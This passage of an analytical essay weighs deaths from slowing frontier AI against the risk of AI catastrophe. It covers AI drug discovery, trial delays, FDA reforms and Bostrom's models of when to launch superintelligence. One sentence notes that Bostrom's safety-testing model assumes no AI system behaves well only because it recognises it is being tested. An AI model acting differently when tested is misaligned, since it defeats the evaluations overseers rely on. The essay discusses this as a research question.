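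The newest methods have hardly any record in patients. Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of DeepMind in 2021 to design drugs with AlphaFold's technology, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 but had not announced any drugs in human trials by the end of July. Hassabis, who runs it, first expected trials by the end of 2025, then by the end of 2026. BCG is hopeful about the next generation of drugs, and Jayanth notes in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* that many companies and universities are working on AI that finds and checks drug targets.

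This reply is a reason to expect better results, but it isn't evidence of them. Drugs take so long to test that those in late trials will always come from AI that is several years old, so believers could give the same reply after any disappointing result. IQVIA's figures cover more recent trials than BCG's but still show no advantage in Phase 2. More capable AI would also have to overcome the shortage of data that Santoro and Levitt describe. Amodei expects it to do this by designing new experiments and ways to measure cells. If he is right, frontier AI could improve Phase 2 results in a way that older tools have not, and a slowdown would harm patients more than the trial record so far suggests.

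Companies could improve their odds without waiting for better models by choosing more targets backed by genetic evidence. The advantage that Minikel and colleagues found for such targets is bigger than the one BCG expects from AI. Genetic evidence also offers a check on AI years before the trials finish. If the targets AI chooses have genetic support much more often than the ones people choose, that would be a good sign.

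Proof in patients will take longer. If a team used today's best AI to choose a target this month and moved as fast as Insilico did with rentosertib, the drug would enter Phase 1 in mid-2029 and finish Phase 2 around the start of 2033. Long before then, governments will have to decide whether to slow frontier AI.

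## How many lives a slowdown would cost

For a single treatment, the cost of delay is a simple multiplication:

lives lost = deaths the treatment would prevent each year × years of delay

More than 188,000 people die of cancer every week, according to Transformer. That is about 9.8 million a year. If a new treatment prevented 1% of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in about 98,000 more deaths. If AI cut cancer deaths by 95%, as Amodei predicted in 2024, a year's delay would result in about 9.3 million more.

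The number of lives lost to a slowdown is the number a treatment would save each year multiplied by the years it is delayed, and both are hard to estimate. The lives saved each year depend on how well the treatment works and how many patients get it. The length of the delay depends on how much of a slowdown in AI turns into a delay for patients.

### From one treatment to all of medicine

*How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023, since updated) puts the number of deaths in 2025 at 63 million, or about 173,000 a day. People sometimes multiply this daily figure by the length of a pause to estimate how many people would die because of it. That estimate is right only if AI would end all deaths, including those from accidents and war, on the day it arrived.

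A more realistic assumption is that medicine improves a little each year and that a slowdown leaves it a year behind. The number of lives lost then depends on how fast death rates fall. Chang, Bolongaita and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Epidemiological and demographic trends and projections in global health*, using United Nations data. They left out the pandemic years and compared people of the same age, so that population ageing would not hide the progress. The yearly averages in the last column are calculated from their totals.

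| Age | Fall in death rate, 1970–2019 | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | about 80% | 3.2% |
| 15–49 | 53% | 1.5% |
| 50–69 | 48% | 1.3% |
| 70 and over | 32% | 0.8% |

Very roughly, a tenth of the people who die are under 15, 15% are between 15 and 49, a quarter are between 50 and 69, and half are 70 or over. Weighting the yearly falls by these shares gives an overall fall of about 1.3% a year. If all progress ran a year late, the extra deaths would be:

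63 million × 1.3% ≈ 0.8 million a year

They would recur every year until medicine caught up. After ten years the total would be nearly 8 million.

This estimate counts every fall in death rates as medical progress that a slowdown would delay. But death rates also fall because of cleaner water, better food, less smoking and the spread of existing treatments to new places. In the 2010s the death rate of children under 15 fell by 8.5% a year in China and 6.3% a year in India, presumably in large part because more families got care that already existed elsewhere. In the United States, where companies launch most new drugs, death rates rose between the ages of 15 and 69 over the same decade but fell among people over 70.

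Nobody has measured how much of future progress will depend on frontier AI. If the share were a fifth, a one-year lag would lead to about 160,000 more deaths a year. If AI made progress ten times as fast, as Amodei expects, the number would be far higher. The table is based on the assumptions that the whole year's delay reaches patients and that the population stays as it was in 2025.

| What frontier AI would do for medicine | Extra deaths from a one-year delay |
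|---|---|
| End all death on arrival | 63 million |
| Make progress ten times as fast | 7 million in the first year, 41 million over ten years |
| Account for all progress at today's rate | 0.8 million a year, 8 million over ten years |
| Account for a fifth of progress at today's rate | 0.16 million a year, 1.6 million over ten years |

The assumption about AI affects the estimates far more than the others do. Over ten years, the number of lives lost is about 25 times as high if AI speeds up progress tenfold as it is if AI accounts for a fifth of ordinary progress. If death rates fell by 1.5% a year instead of 1.3%, the figures in the last two rows would rise by only about 15%.

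The same delay will also lead to more deaths as populations age. Chang and colleagues cite a projection that yearly deaths will rise from 7.5 per 1,000 people in 2019 to 9.5 in 2050, even though death rates at each age keep falling.

Counting deaths gives the death of a newborn the same weight as the death of a 90-year-old. AI companies mostly promise to cure diseases of later life, such as cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's, so preventing one of these deaths would usually add fewer years of life than saving a child. But death rates have fallen most slowly among the old, so AI has more room to improve on past progress there.

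### How much of the delay reaches patients

Long trials do not by themselves shrink the delay, because a drug that enters them a year late comes out a year late. But a one-year slowdown in AI can still delay treatments by less than a year, which adds a third number to the multiplication:

lives lost = deaths prevented each year × length of the slowdown × share of it that reaches patients

One reason is that hospitals can run only a limited number of trials. Suppose they can test 100 new drugs a year and companies have 150 ready. If a slowdown cuts the supply to 120, hospitals still test 100. Companies are choosing from a smaller and perhaps weaker set, so patients lose something, but not a year of medical progress. This could easily happen if AI produces the glut of drug candidates that the investor Bruce Booth expects.

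Drug companies and hospitals also have to clean up their records, train staff and buy equipment before they can use a better model. They can do this during a pause. If the work would have taken a year anyway, a one-year pause delays them little.

AI developers might also catch up after a slowdown. A pause on training could be followed by a sudden jump in AI ability, which would be dangerous but would shorten the delay for patients.

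The share could also be more than one. If a pause broke up research teams or outlasted the reasons for it, a planned one-year delay might turn into two or three.

### What holds a drug back after its discovery

AI tools spread quickly through the drug industry in 2025, yet drug development got slower. According to Roland, the median time in clinical development rose to 10 years, matching the longest of the past decade. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the median was 9.7 years in 2023, before it fell briefly in 2024.

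IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) attributes the increase to longer trials and to the gaps between them, which grew by three months. Some of the increase comes from cancer trials, which take longer than most and made up a larger share of the total, though they recruited patients faster than before. IQVIA (2026) adds that companies had made trials slightly simpler, with fewer conditions for joining and somewhat fewer participants, so complexity can't explain the increase.

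Roland found no sign that AI had sped up the industry as a whole, but this doesn't rule out that AI can save time. A drug finishing now after ten years began its trials in about 2015, so Roland's figure largely measures how companies worked before they had today's models.

Better organisation can make early clinical trials much faster without a more advanced AI model. In the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), Karim Mikhail, who runs the agency's centre for vaccines and other biological products, writes that a Phase 1 trial can take up to two years in the United States but nine months in China. Even after the FDA lets an American trial go ahead, an ethics board must review it, hospitals must sign contracts and doctors must find patients. The usual gap is probably less than 15 months, because Mikhail is comparing slow American trials with Chinese ones and wants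 support for his reforms.

Other delays are biological. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, told Transformer that improving a drug's odds of working doesn't make it faster to prove that it works, since researchers still have to wait for the outcome. Jacob Kimmel of NewLimit has the same problem in ageing research, because he can't speed up a study of how long monkeys live.

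AI could help find early signs that predict later outcomes, but it would have to learn from trials that run at today's speed. Once researchers had established a good early sign for a disease, every later drug for that disease could get through trials faster.

Finally, a drug has to be manufactured and reach patients. Factory capacity limits how many people can have a personalised vaccine such as intismeran. New drugs also spread unevenly between countries. The IQVIA Institute counted 79 new medicines launched in 2025, 30 of them only in China. A treatment that reaches a third of the people who need it saves only about a third as many lives as it would if it reached everyone, so delaying it also leads to about a third as many deaths.

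### What the US regulator has changed

The FDA has made several attempts since 2025 to shorten these stages. Its most debated change is to require only one large trial of a new drug, where it used to ask for two for most drugs. RAPS, an association for people who work in drug regulation, reported in 2025 that Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, planned this change. He and a senior colleague made it official in February 2026 (Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). A company must also provide supporting evidence, for example from animals or from similar drugs.

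Requiring two trials guards against useless drugs that look good by luck. A useless drug passes a single trial about 250 times in 10,000, but passes two trials only about six times in 10,000. Prasad and Makary think the second trial is no longer worth its price, because scientists now understand much better how drugs work and can check whether a drug does what it should in the body. They estimate that one such trial costs $30 million to $150 million.

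Whether they are right depends on how many of the drugs entering trials work. Suppose 60 out of 100 work, and a working drug has a 90% chance of passing each trial. If two trials are required, about 49 working drugs pass and almost no useless ones. If one is required, 54 working drugs and one useless one pass, which seems a good trade. But if only ten of the 100 drugs work, dropping the second trial adds about one working drug and two useless ones. In either case, the supporting evidence should rule out some of the useless drugs.

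The same calculation applies to AI. The FDA can safely ask for less proof if AI makes most drug candidates good, but if AI only produces more candidates, asking for less proof would let more useless drugs through. Amodei, who expects AI to bring many drugs that "work really well out of the blue", wants regulators to approve the best ones faster. Teslo prefers more and faster early human trials to lower standards. So far, AI-discovered drugs have done no better than others in Phase 2 trials, which gives the FDA little reason to trust them more.

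The new rule may save more money than time. Companies often run their two large trials side by side, as Generate Biomedicines is doing with its asthma antibody, so dropping one doesn't necessarily produce results sooner, though it does free patients and hospitals for other trials. AJMC, a publication on managed care, expects the change to matter mostly for common diseases, because the FDA already approved many drugs for cancer and rare diseases after one trial.

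Common diseases are also where a second trial may be most useful. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* reports a warning that even one large trial may not reveal all the benefits and risks of a drug for diabetes or high cholesterol. Prasad and Makary say the FDA can still demand two trials in some cases, such as when nobody knows exactly how a drug works. In *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, Al-Faruque (2026) reports that former FDA officials criticised how the agency developed and announced the policy. The campaign group Public Citizen objects that Prasad and Makary predicted a "surge in drug development" without citing evidence.

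In June 2026 the US health department, HHS, announced Operation TrialBlazer, a wider programme that included draft guidance on the one-trial rule and several measures to get drugs into people sooner. Companies often send the FDA more data than it needs before a first trial, because they fear it will otherwise block the trial. The FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) now specifies what manufacturing information they must provide, and estimates that they can save six to 12 months by preparing only that. This is the agency's own forecast, and companies that already sent only what was necessary will save no time.

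The FDA also started a pilot scheme on 15 September in which universities and other research institutions help companies prepare their applications for first trials (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, says there is strong interest in it (RAPS, *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*), but it is too early to tell whether it saves time.

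AI plays a direct part in another FDA project. In April the agency announced that two trials, involving AstraZeneca and Amgen, would send it results as they came in. Normally hospitals report to the company, which analyses the data and passes them on much later. The head of Paradigm Health, which supplies the software, says the FDA could see important signals within days instead of months. HHS published a long list of favourable comments on the project. Analysts at Evercore ISI were more restrained than the others on the list, calling it "a logical next step" rather than a major change. The project can shorten the wait between a result and a decision, but it cannot make patients respond to a drug any sooner.

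For rare diseases, which may have too few patients for an ordinary trial, the FDA issued draft guidance in February on treatments made for individual patients (Arnold & Porter (2026)). In October it followed with a new plan for reviewing rare-disease drugs. One analyst thought the plan might leave investors with less of a "guessing game" (Jensen (2026), *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*).

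Regulators can also add delays. AJMC points out that the FDA was examining vaccines more strictly while it relaxed its rules for drugs, and had at first refused to review Moderna's new flu vaccine. *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays* (Bilodeau, 2026) criticises the government's programme for leaving in place delays that are not the regulator's fault. The growing gaps between trials are probably one example.

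If reforms brought every new treatment forward by six months, they would save about as many lives as would be lost to a six-month lag. A government that slowed AI could therefore offset some of the harm by speeding up trials. Opponents of a slowdown can fairly answer that the government could speed up trials without slowing AI, and save even more lives. Reform would also make a slowdown more harmful in one respect, because once trials had room for every good candidate, patients would feel the loss of better AI more directly.

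### Would more capable AI remove these obstacles?

People who expect AI to transform medicine know that trials are slow. Many think sufficiently capable AI would solve that problem too. Others think institutions will determine how fast medicine advances, however capable AI becomes.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take the second view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to change society greatly, but they think society will change only as fast as people and organisations can adapt. They criticise people who believe that superintelligence will remove every obstacle, including AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics. Two of the three had earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

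They are just as critical of people who point to clinical trials and consider the matter closed. They think anyone who identifies this obstacle should then ask whether drug testing could be faster, for example by doing more of it on computers, and what prevents that now. They predict that someone will have to reform the system before AI can make the ten-year wait for cures much shorter.

The opposing argument is based on how much work advanced AI could do. If the equivalent of 100 million highly competent people could work only on drug development, they could plan every trial, find every eligible patient, redesign factories and train new workers. They might even find ways to establish that a drug works without testing it on people. Regulators could then change their rules, or patients could buy the drugs in countries that already had.

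The leukaemia drug imatinib supports part of this argument. The FDA approved it in 2001 because it restored patients' blood counts, without waiting to see whether they lived longer. Prasad and Makary note that deaths from the disease later fell so clearly that the change shows up in national statistics. When a drug is that good, and scientists know exactly why it works, an early sign may be enough to justify approval. But such drugs are rare, because most cancers don't have a single molecular cause that one drug can block.

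Replacing human trials altogether would be much harder. Developers would first have to test an AI's predictions against real trials. To show with 95% confidence that the AI was right at least 95% of the time, they would need it to predict 59 results in a row correctly. This is feasible because companies finish many trials every year, and the developers could publish the AI's predictions before the results came in. A good record would still be most useful to regulators for judging drugs similar to those already tested. The drugs that matter most may work in entirely new ways, and a writer in Transformer argues that AI can't simulate a disease whose course nobody has fully recorded in a living body.

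The evidence so far favours Kapoor and colleagues, because AI improved greatly between 2023 and 2025 without making drug development faster. But nobody has yet tried to run trials with AI as capable as the optimists have in mind, so they could still be right. If Kapoor and colleagues are right and reform is slow, a one-year slowdown would probably lead to hundreds of thousands of additional deaths, or fewer, for each year that medicine lagged. It would lead to millions if the optimists are right.

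### What medicine could still gain during a pause

The IQVIA Institute expects companies to launch 70 to 80 new medicines a year for the next five years, based on past success rates and the number of drugs now in late trials. Almost all of these would arrive on schedule during a pause on new AI models.

Researchers could also get more out of the AI they already have. A Transformer writer who doubts that superintelligence would cure cancer quickly thinks today's models "still can and should be put to work", especially where good data exist. Several of the American projects take this approach. HHS is looking for ways to use electronic health records to tell patients about trials they could join. ARPA-H is funding AI that predicts whether a drug will be safe, and at what dose, before any volunteer takes it. Hospitals and laboratories could continue all this work with existing models, unless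 the pause restricted the use of those models too.

These gains would happen without a pause too, so they don't cancel the harm a pause would do. Patients would lose the difference between what existing models can do and what better ones would have done. If existing models could provide four-fifths of the benefit that medicine would otherwise have got from AI in the first year of a pause, the lowest estimate would fall from 160,000 deaths per year of lag to about 30,000.

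The difference between pausing and continuing would grow as the pause went on. In the first year, most hospitals and drug companies would still be learning to use the models they had. By the tenth, they would have tried the obvious uses, and more and more of the remaining problems would need better AI. A ten-year pause would therefore probably lead to more than ten times as many deaths as a one-year pause. Many of those deaths would come long after the pause ended, when drugs that researchers could have found during it were still in trials.

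## Weighing lives lost to delay against the risk of catastrophe

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. If a year's slowdown lowered the catastrophe probability (the chance that launching advanced AI kills everyone, or nearly everyone) by one percentage point, it would save 82 million of them on average. A slowdown therefore prevents more deaths than it causes if:

fall in catastrophe probability > deaths from the delay / 8.2 billion

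If frontier AI accounts for a fifth of medical progress at today's rate, a one-year delay leads to about 1.6 million deaths over ten years. To offset those deaths, the slowdown has to lower the probability of catastrophe by only 0.02 percentage points. The required reduction is 0.5 points if AI makes medical progress ten times as fast, and 0.8 points if AI would end all death on arrival.

Whether a year of safety research could achieve that depends on the initial probability of catastrophe. If that probability is 20% and the research removes a tenth of it, the risk falls by two percentage points, which is enough to justify the delay even under the boldest assumption about cures. If it is 5%, the same research lowers the risk by half a percentage point, which is not enough under that assumption.

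Counting deaths is crude because everyone dies eventually. A catastrophe or a late cure takes away years of life, so formal models count those years instead. Modelers also have to decide whose years matter. The person-affecting view includes only the interests of people who exist now, while the impersonal view also includes those of people who might exist in the future.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

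Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. The patient may die on the operating table, but without the operation her small daily chance of dying adds up. She might also wait for a better surgeon, if she can survive that long. Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette instead, which Bostrom thinks is wrong because someone who refuses to play stays healthy.

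His first model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. He takes the person-affecting view and estimates that people alive today have about 40 years left on average. If the launch goes well, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. Launching raises life expectancy if:

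(1 − catastrophe probability) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any catastrophe probability below 97%.

That figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the highest acceptable probability would be 33%. If AI doubled the human lifespan, as Amodei predicts, it would add about 73 years, and the limit would be about 65%.

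### How long to wait

In practice nobody has to choose between now and never. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom's second model finds the launch date that gives people alive today the most years on average:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

- **t\*** is the best number of years to wait. If the formula gives zero or less, the best choice is to launch at once.
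- **p0** is the catastrophe probability if the launch happened today.
- **r** is the speed of safety progress. If research removes a share g of the remaining risk each year, r = −ln(1 − g). For g = 10%, r is about 0.105.
- **m0** is the yearly death rate before the launch, which Bostrom sets at 1/40.
- **m1** is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, which he sets at 1/1,400.

Each extra year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before they can benefit from it. At first the gain in safety may be larger. It shrinks as the risk falls, and the best moment to launch comes when the two effects balance. That happens when:

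catastrophe probability = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

With g = 10%, this threshold is 18.6%. The risk takes about eight months to fall that far if it starts at 20%, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%. If it is already below 18.6%, launching at once is the best choice under the model, even though the launch might have nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

In the model, the best wait is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate pace. At an initial risk of 50%, it is 9.4 years if research removes 10% of the risk each year and 3.9 years if it removes 50%, because the work is done sooner. If research removes only 1% a year, the model favours launching at once, since patients would die while AI became hardly any safer.

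The table shows how the results depend on what AI does for medicine, assuming that research removes 10% of the risk each year. Bostrom gives the last row, and the other waits follow from his formula.

| Average years left after a successful launch | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Best wait at 20% risk | Best wait at 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 15.7 years | 24.4 years |
| 60 | 33% | 10.8 years | 19.5 years |
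| 80 | 50% | 7.0 years | 15.7 years |
| 1,400 | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |

How long to wait depends heavily on the size of the expected medical gain. Someone who expects superintelligence to end ageing has reason to accept a great deal of danger, while someone who expects it to add 10 or 20 years of life should want to wait more than a decade, even at the same 20% risk. Above a certain size, a larger gain makes little difference to the best wait. If nobody ever died after a successful launch, the best waits would still be about five months and 9.1 years.

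In Bostrom's model, death rates fall on the day of the launch, but allowing time for medical trials would change the results little. If the new treatments took ten years to get through trials, the best wait at 20% risk would rise only from eight months to nine, because ten years is so short compared with the 1,400 years people could then live. The slowness of trials is therefore a much weaker objection to Bostrom's argument than the concern that AI may never produce treatments that let people live that long.

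### Too many deaths in the model

Another of Bostrom's simplifications matters far more. He assumes a yearly death rate of 1/40, which would mean about 205 million deaths a year. The real number is about 63 million, or slightly under 0.8% of the population.

He chose 1/40 because a constant annual death rate of that size gives people the right average of 40 years left to live. But real death rates rise steeply with age, and most people alive today will die several decades from now. Waiting a few years therefore leads to far fewer deaths than the model assumes.

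With the real death rate, the formula gives a best wait of about 11 years at 20% risk. People alive today would age during that time and die at a somewhat higher rate, which shortens the best wait to roughly ten years. So even someone who counts only living people, and believes superintelligence would let them live 1,400 years, has good reason to wait much longer than eight months. The correction doesn't affect the 97% figure, which depends only on the average number of years left.

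### What a very long life is worth

So far, a year of life in the distant future has counted as much as a year of life now. Many people care less about distant benefits, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, a year of life in 2050 counts for about half as much as one now. At this rate, 1,400 years of life count as about 33 and 40 years count as about 18, so the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice falls from 97% to 44%.

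In the timing formula, the discount rate ρ appears once:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + ρ + r) / (m0 − m1)]

Bostrom also considers two other changes. Life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer, and each extra year might be worth less to someone who already has many, just as an extra $100 means less to a rich person. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, even though their life expectancy would be the same. He models this with estimates from health economics. The table shows his results when safety research removes 10% of the risk each year.

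| Assumptions | Best wait at 20% risk | Best wait at 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | Launch at once | 6.7 years |
| The same, but extra years are worth less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting usually favours waiting, because it reduces the value of the distant reward but barely reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon. But if life after the launch would be much better, impatient people also want it sooner, and if the improvement is large enough, discounting shortens the wait.

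The changes in the table are modest, but discounting matters much more when safety progress is slow. If the risk is 50% and research removes only 1% of it a year, a 3% discount rate turns an immediate launch into a wait of 29 years.

Bostrom may still overvalue very long lives, since he extrapolates from estimates for ordinary lifespans to more than a thousand years. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom doubts that most people want what Bostrom's model offers them. He imagines asking the average person what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. He expects that they would reject even 1%, though this is a guess and not a survey result. If many people do place little value on the extra centuries, they have much less to gain from superintelligence, and the best wait for them is closer to that for someone with 50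 or 60 years left to live than for someone with 1,400.

### A short pause once the system exists

Safety research may speed up once there is a finished system to study. In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after developers build the system, and at 25% a year for the following year. The rate then drops to 5% or 10% a year for five years, and to 2% a year after that.

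On these assumptions, the first 1.3 years remove nearly half the risk. If progress then drops to 5% a year, the next five years remove less than a quarter of what is left. Pausing therefore makes sense, but usually not for long. If the system already existed, the best pause would be 3.6 months at an initial risk of 5%, 1.3 years at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years at 80% or more.

Bostrom assumes that progress slows down at exactly these points. The recommended pause is short because he assumes that fast progress will be brief, and no one has yet had such a system to study. If fast progress lasted five years, the best pause could be much longer.

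When Bostrom also lets people choose how quickly to build the system, building it faster is often better in the model. Suppose building it would normally take five years and the initial risk is 20%. The best plan is to build it immediately, if that is possible, and launch it 1.3 years later, which is 3.7 years ahead of schedule. This is what he means by "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan works only if the developer is willing to pause before launching. He notes that the leading company is only a few months ahead of its rivals, so a pause of 1.3 years would need their agreement or a government's help.

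The length of a fixed pause also can't change with what researchers learn during it, so Bostrom adds safety tests to the model. At the start, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and seven probabilities of catastrophe, ranging from 1% to 99%, are equally likely. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 20% risk of catastrophe fails the test 20% of the time. Such a test can reveal a very dangerous system but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

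Even these weak tests help a little, because developers can launch sooner if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it fails. In one scenario, the average pause grows from 1.3 years to 3.2, and the risk at launch falls from 20% to 17%. In another, the pause shrinks from 6.3 years to 4.2, and the risk at launch rises from 15% to 17%. But the model assumes that no system behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

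### If medicine improves first

Fewer people would die during a delay if other medical advances had already raised the average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 80. By Bostrom's formula, the best length of delay before launching superintelligence would then rise from eight months to 6.6 years at a 20% risk of catastrophe, and from 9.4 years to 15.3 years at a 50% risk.

The advances don't need to have arrived yet, as long as people expect them. Bostrom imagines everyone becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. A 50-year delay would then carry about the same risk of dying as a delay of less than ten years does now, and most people alive today could expect to live to the end of it.

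In his more detailed model, he tries an extreme case in which death rates fall to 1/1,400 as soon as the system exists but before anyone launches it. If the system existed today with a 50% risk, the best pause would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3 years with a 3% discount rate, and to 14.9 years with a 1.5% rate.

People who want to slow general AI have a further reason to support specialised medical AI. Its cures would save lives directly, so fewer people would die while superintelligence was delayed for safety. Even someone who thinks only superintelligence can end ageing could support both policies, because better medicine would help more people live long enough to benefit.

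Bostrom never estimates how likely such advances are, although he admits they could delay the best launch date considerably. One reader complained that he models safety progress in great detail but covers this possibility only in a side calculation. On the general point, Bostrom said that research on longer life has progressed slowly so far. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he considers another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

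Death rates could also rise first if nearly finished AI systems helped people make biological weapons or start wars. Bostrom thinks a rise is more likely than a sudden fall, because new treatments must go through trials and then reach billions of people. If the death rate in his model doubled once the system existed, the best pause at 20% risk would shrink from 1.3 years to less than seven months.

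### Wealth and longer lives

The economist Charles Jones studied a similar choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his model, AI makes the economy grow faster but carries a fixed chance of human extinction each year, and society has to decide how long to keep using it. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value as people get richer. Society can also accept much more risk if AI lowers death rates.

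A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year, and AI would make everyone ten times richer. They should accept the risk of extinction if:

(1 − risk) × (6 + value of the extra wealth) > 6

If AI also doubled people's remaining years of life, the left side would be twice as large. The table gives the highest acceptable risk in each case. The figures illustrate the reasoning and are not Jones's own thresholds.

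| Value of being ten times richer, in years of today's consumption | Wealth only | Wealth and twice as many years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 (extra wealth loses value slowly) | 28% | 64% |
| 0.9 (faster) | 13% | 57% |
| 0.5 (faster still) | 8% | 54% |

In the last two cases, even unlimited wealth would barely raise the limits in the middle column. Someone who can already buy nearly everything she wants gains little from more money and would lose a great deal by dying. Extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way, because she can enjoy her wealth in each of them. Doubling them raises the acceptable risk above 50% in every case.

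The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends more on medicine than on economic growth. If AI brought great wealth but only modest improvements in health, people who already live comfortably would have little reason to accept that risk.

### Counting people who don't exist yet

On the impersonal view, a catastrophe is far worse, because it also prevents everyone who might have lived later from existing. Bostrom himself made the best-known version of this argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), reasoning from the fact that galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity might have a billion years ahead, a 1% chance of losing them all is as bad as losing ten million years for certain. He concluded that a delay of more than ten million years would be worth it to lower existential risk, the risk that humanity is wiped out or its potential permanently ruined, by one percentage point.

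This is how long a delay would be worth accepting, not how long anyone would need to wait. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the one-off risk of the launch against the background risk that something else destroys humanity in the meantime. In his model, waiting makes sense as long as another year of safety work adds more to humanity's chance of survival than the background risk takes away.

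Bostrom's formula can give a rough idea of how long this would take. The yearly risk of extinction from other causes replaces m0, and m1 becomes zero, on the assumption that a successful launch would end those other dangers. Suppose the initial catastrophe probability is 20% and research removes 10% of it each year:

| Yearly risk of extinction from other causes | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8 years |
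| 0.1% | 29 years |
| 0.01% | 51 years |

With a background risk of 0.1%, the chance of catastrophe at launch would be just under 1%, compared with 18.6% in Bostrom's person-affecting model. The impersonal view therefore supports delaying launch for decades, but not banning AI permanently. A delay that long would lead to a great many deaths if AI could end most disease. The case for delay fails if safety research makes no progress, because waiting would then achieve nothing.

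Haggstrom was shocked that Bostrom, whose earlier work did so much to make people care about extinction, now seemed to favour speed. But Bostrom had already noted in his 2003 paper that someone who counts only living people would have to weigh the danger of a catastrophe against the danger of dying of old age. He had meant to cover the impersonal view in the new paper too, but left it for later because the text was getting too long. He says that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible view.

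Haggstrom considers this an excuse. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish the half of the analysis that favours speed, at a time when policymakers might act on it.

Most people probably hold neither view in its pure form. One reader rebuilt Bostrom's timing model and asked what would happen if people gave up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the wait before launch rose from eight months to 11 years. People would still live for another 1,008 years on average, and the chance of catastrophe at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. So if superintelligence is as good for medicine as Bostrom assumes, even a little concern for future generations would justify a much longer delay.

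Bostrom's readers disagreed about how much people care about future generations. Some thought they care little, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people, when asked directly, did not rate extinction as uniquely bad. Others pointed out that governments plan for nuclear waste centuries ahead, and that almost any politician would be horrified to learn that everyone had become infertile, even if people now alive lived happily. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on people alive today than on future generations. Both sides can be right, because the case for the longer wait requires people to care only somewhat about future generations, not as much as they care about themselves.

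### Would the same sum justify killing 97% of people?

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the catastrophe probability can also stand for the share of humanity that dies in the launch. A critic saw that the now-or-never model would then favour a plan that nearly everyone would call monstrous. In the critic's example, a treatment would let 3% of people live another 1,400 years, but somebody could make it only by killing the other 97%, chosen at random. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, so the model favours the plan for the same reason that it favours a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone. (The exact limit is slightly above 97%.)

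The critic then argued that the gamble on superintelligence is even worse, because survivors of the mass killing could have children and rebuild, while a failed gamble would leave nobody alive. On this argument, anyone who rejects the mass killing and cares at all about humanity's future should also reject the gamble.

Bostrom replied that the now-or-never model shows only that life expectancy would rise under the assumptions he chose, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model leaves out fairness and the falling value of extra years, so he went on to build others. He also thinks there may be good reasons to treat killing people differently from allowing a technology to develop, even if the numbers are the same. Some people care about equality, and a lottery that gives a few people 1,400 years and everyone else nothing is extremely unequal.

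The distinction between killing people and risking their lives is reasonable. A surgeon may perform an operation that kills one patient in ten, but may not kill one person to save nine others. However, the surgeon may operate only because the patient has agreed, and people have not agreed to the launch of superintelligence. Without their agreement, the difference between risking their lives and taking them is much smaller.

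The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who uses the 97% figure to guide policy, but it does not show that Bostrom's calculation is wrong about self-interest. A person who cared only about her own life expectancy should accept either plan, because each gives her the same 3% chance of living for 1,400 years.

The critic points out that the later models have the same problem with less extreme numbers. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety research removes 5% of it a year. Under Bostrom's basic timing model, the best time to launch is when the risk is still 32%. Waiting a few more decades could bring it close to zero, but most people alive today would die first. Whether a 32% chance of killing everyone is better than waiting depends on moral questions that can't be answered with the formula.

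### The inputs are guesses

Nobody has measured the probability of catastrophe, and the expert estimates that Soares cited range from 2% to above 90%. In Bostrom's basic model, assuming safety progress of 10% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately if the probability is 2%, to wait eight months if it is 20%, and to wait 15 years if it is 90%.

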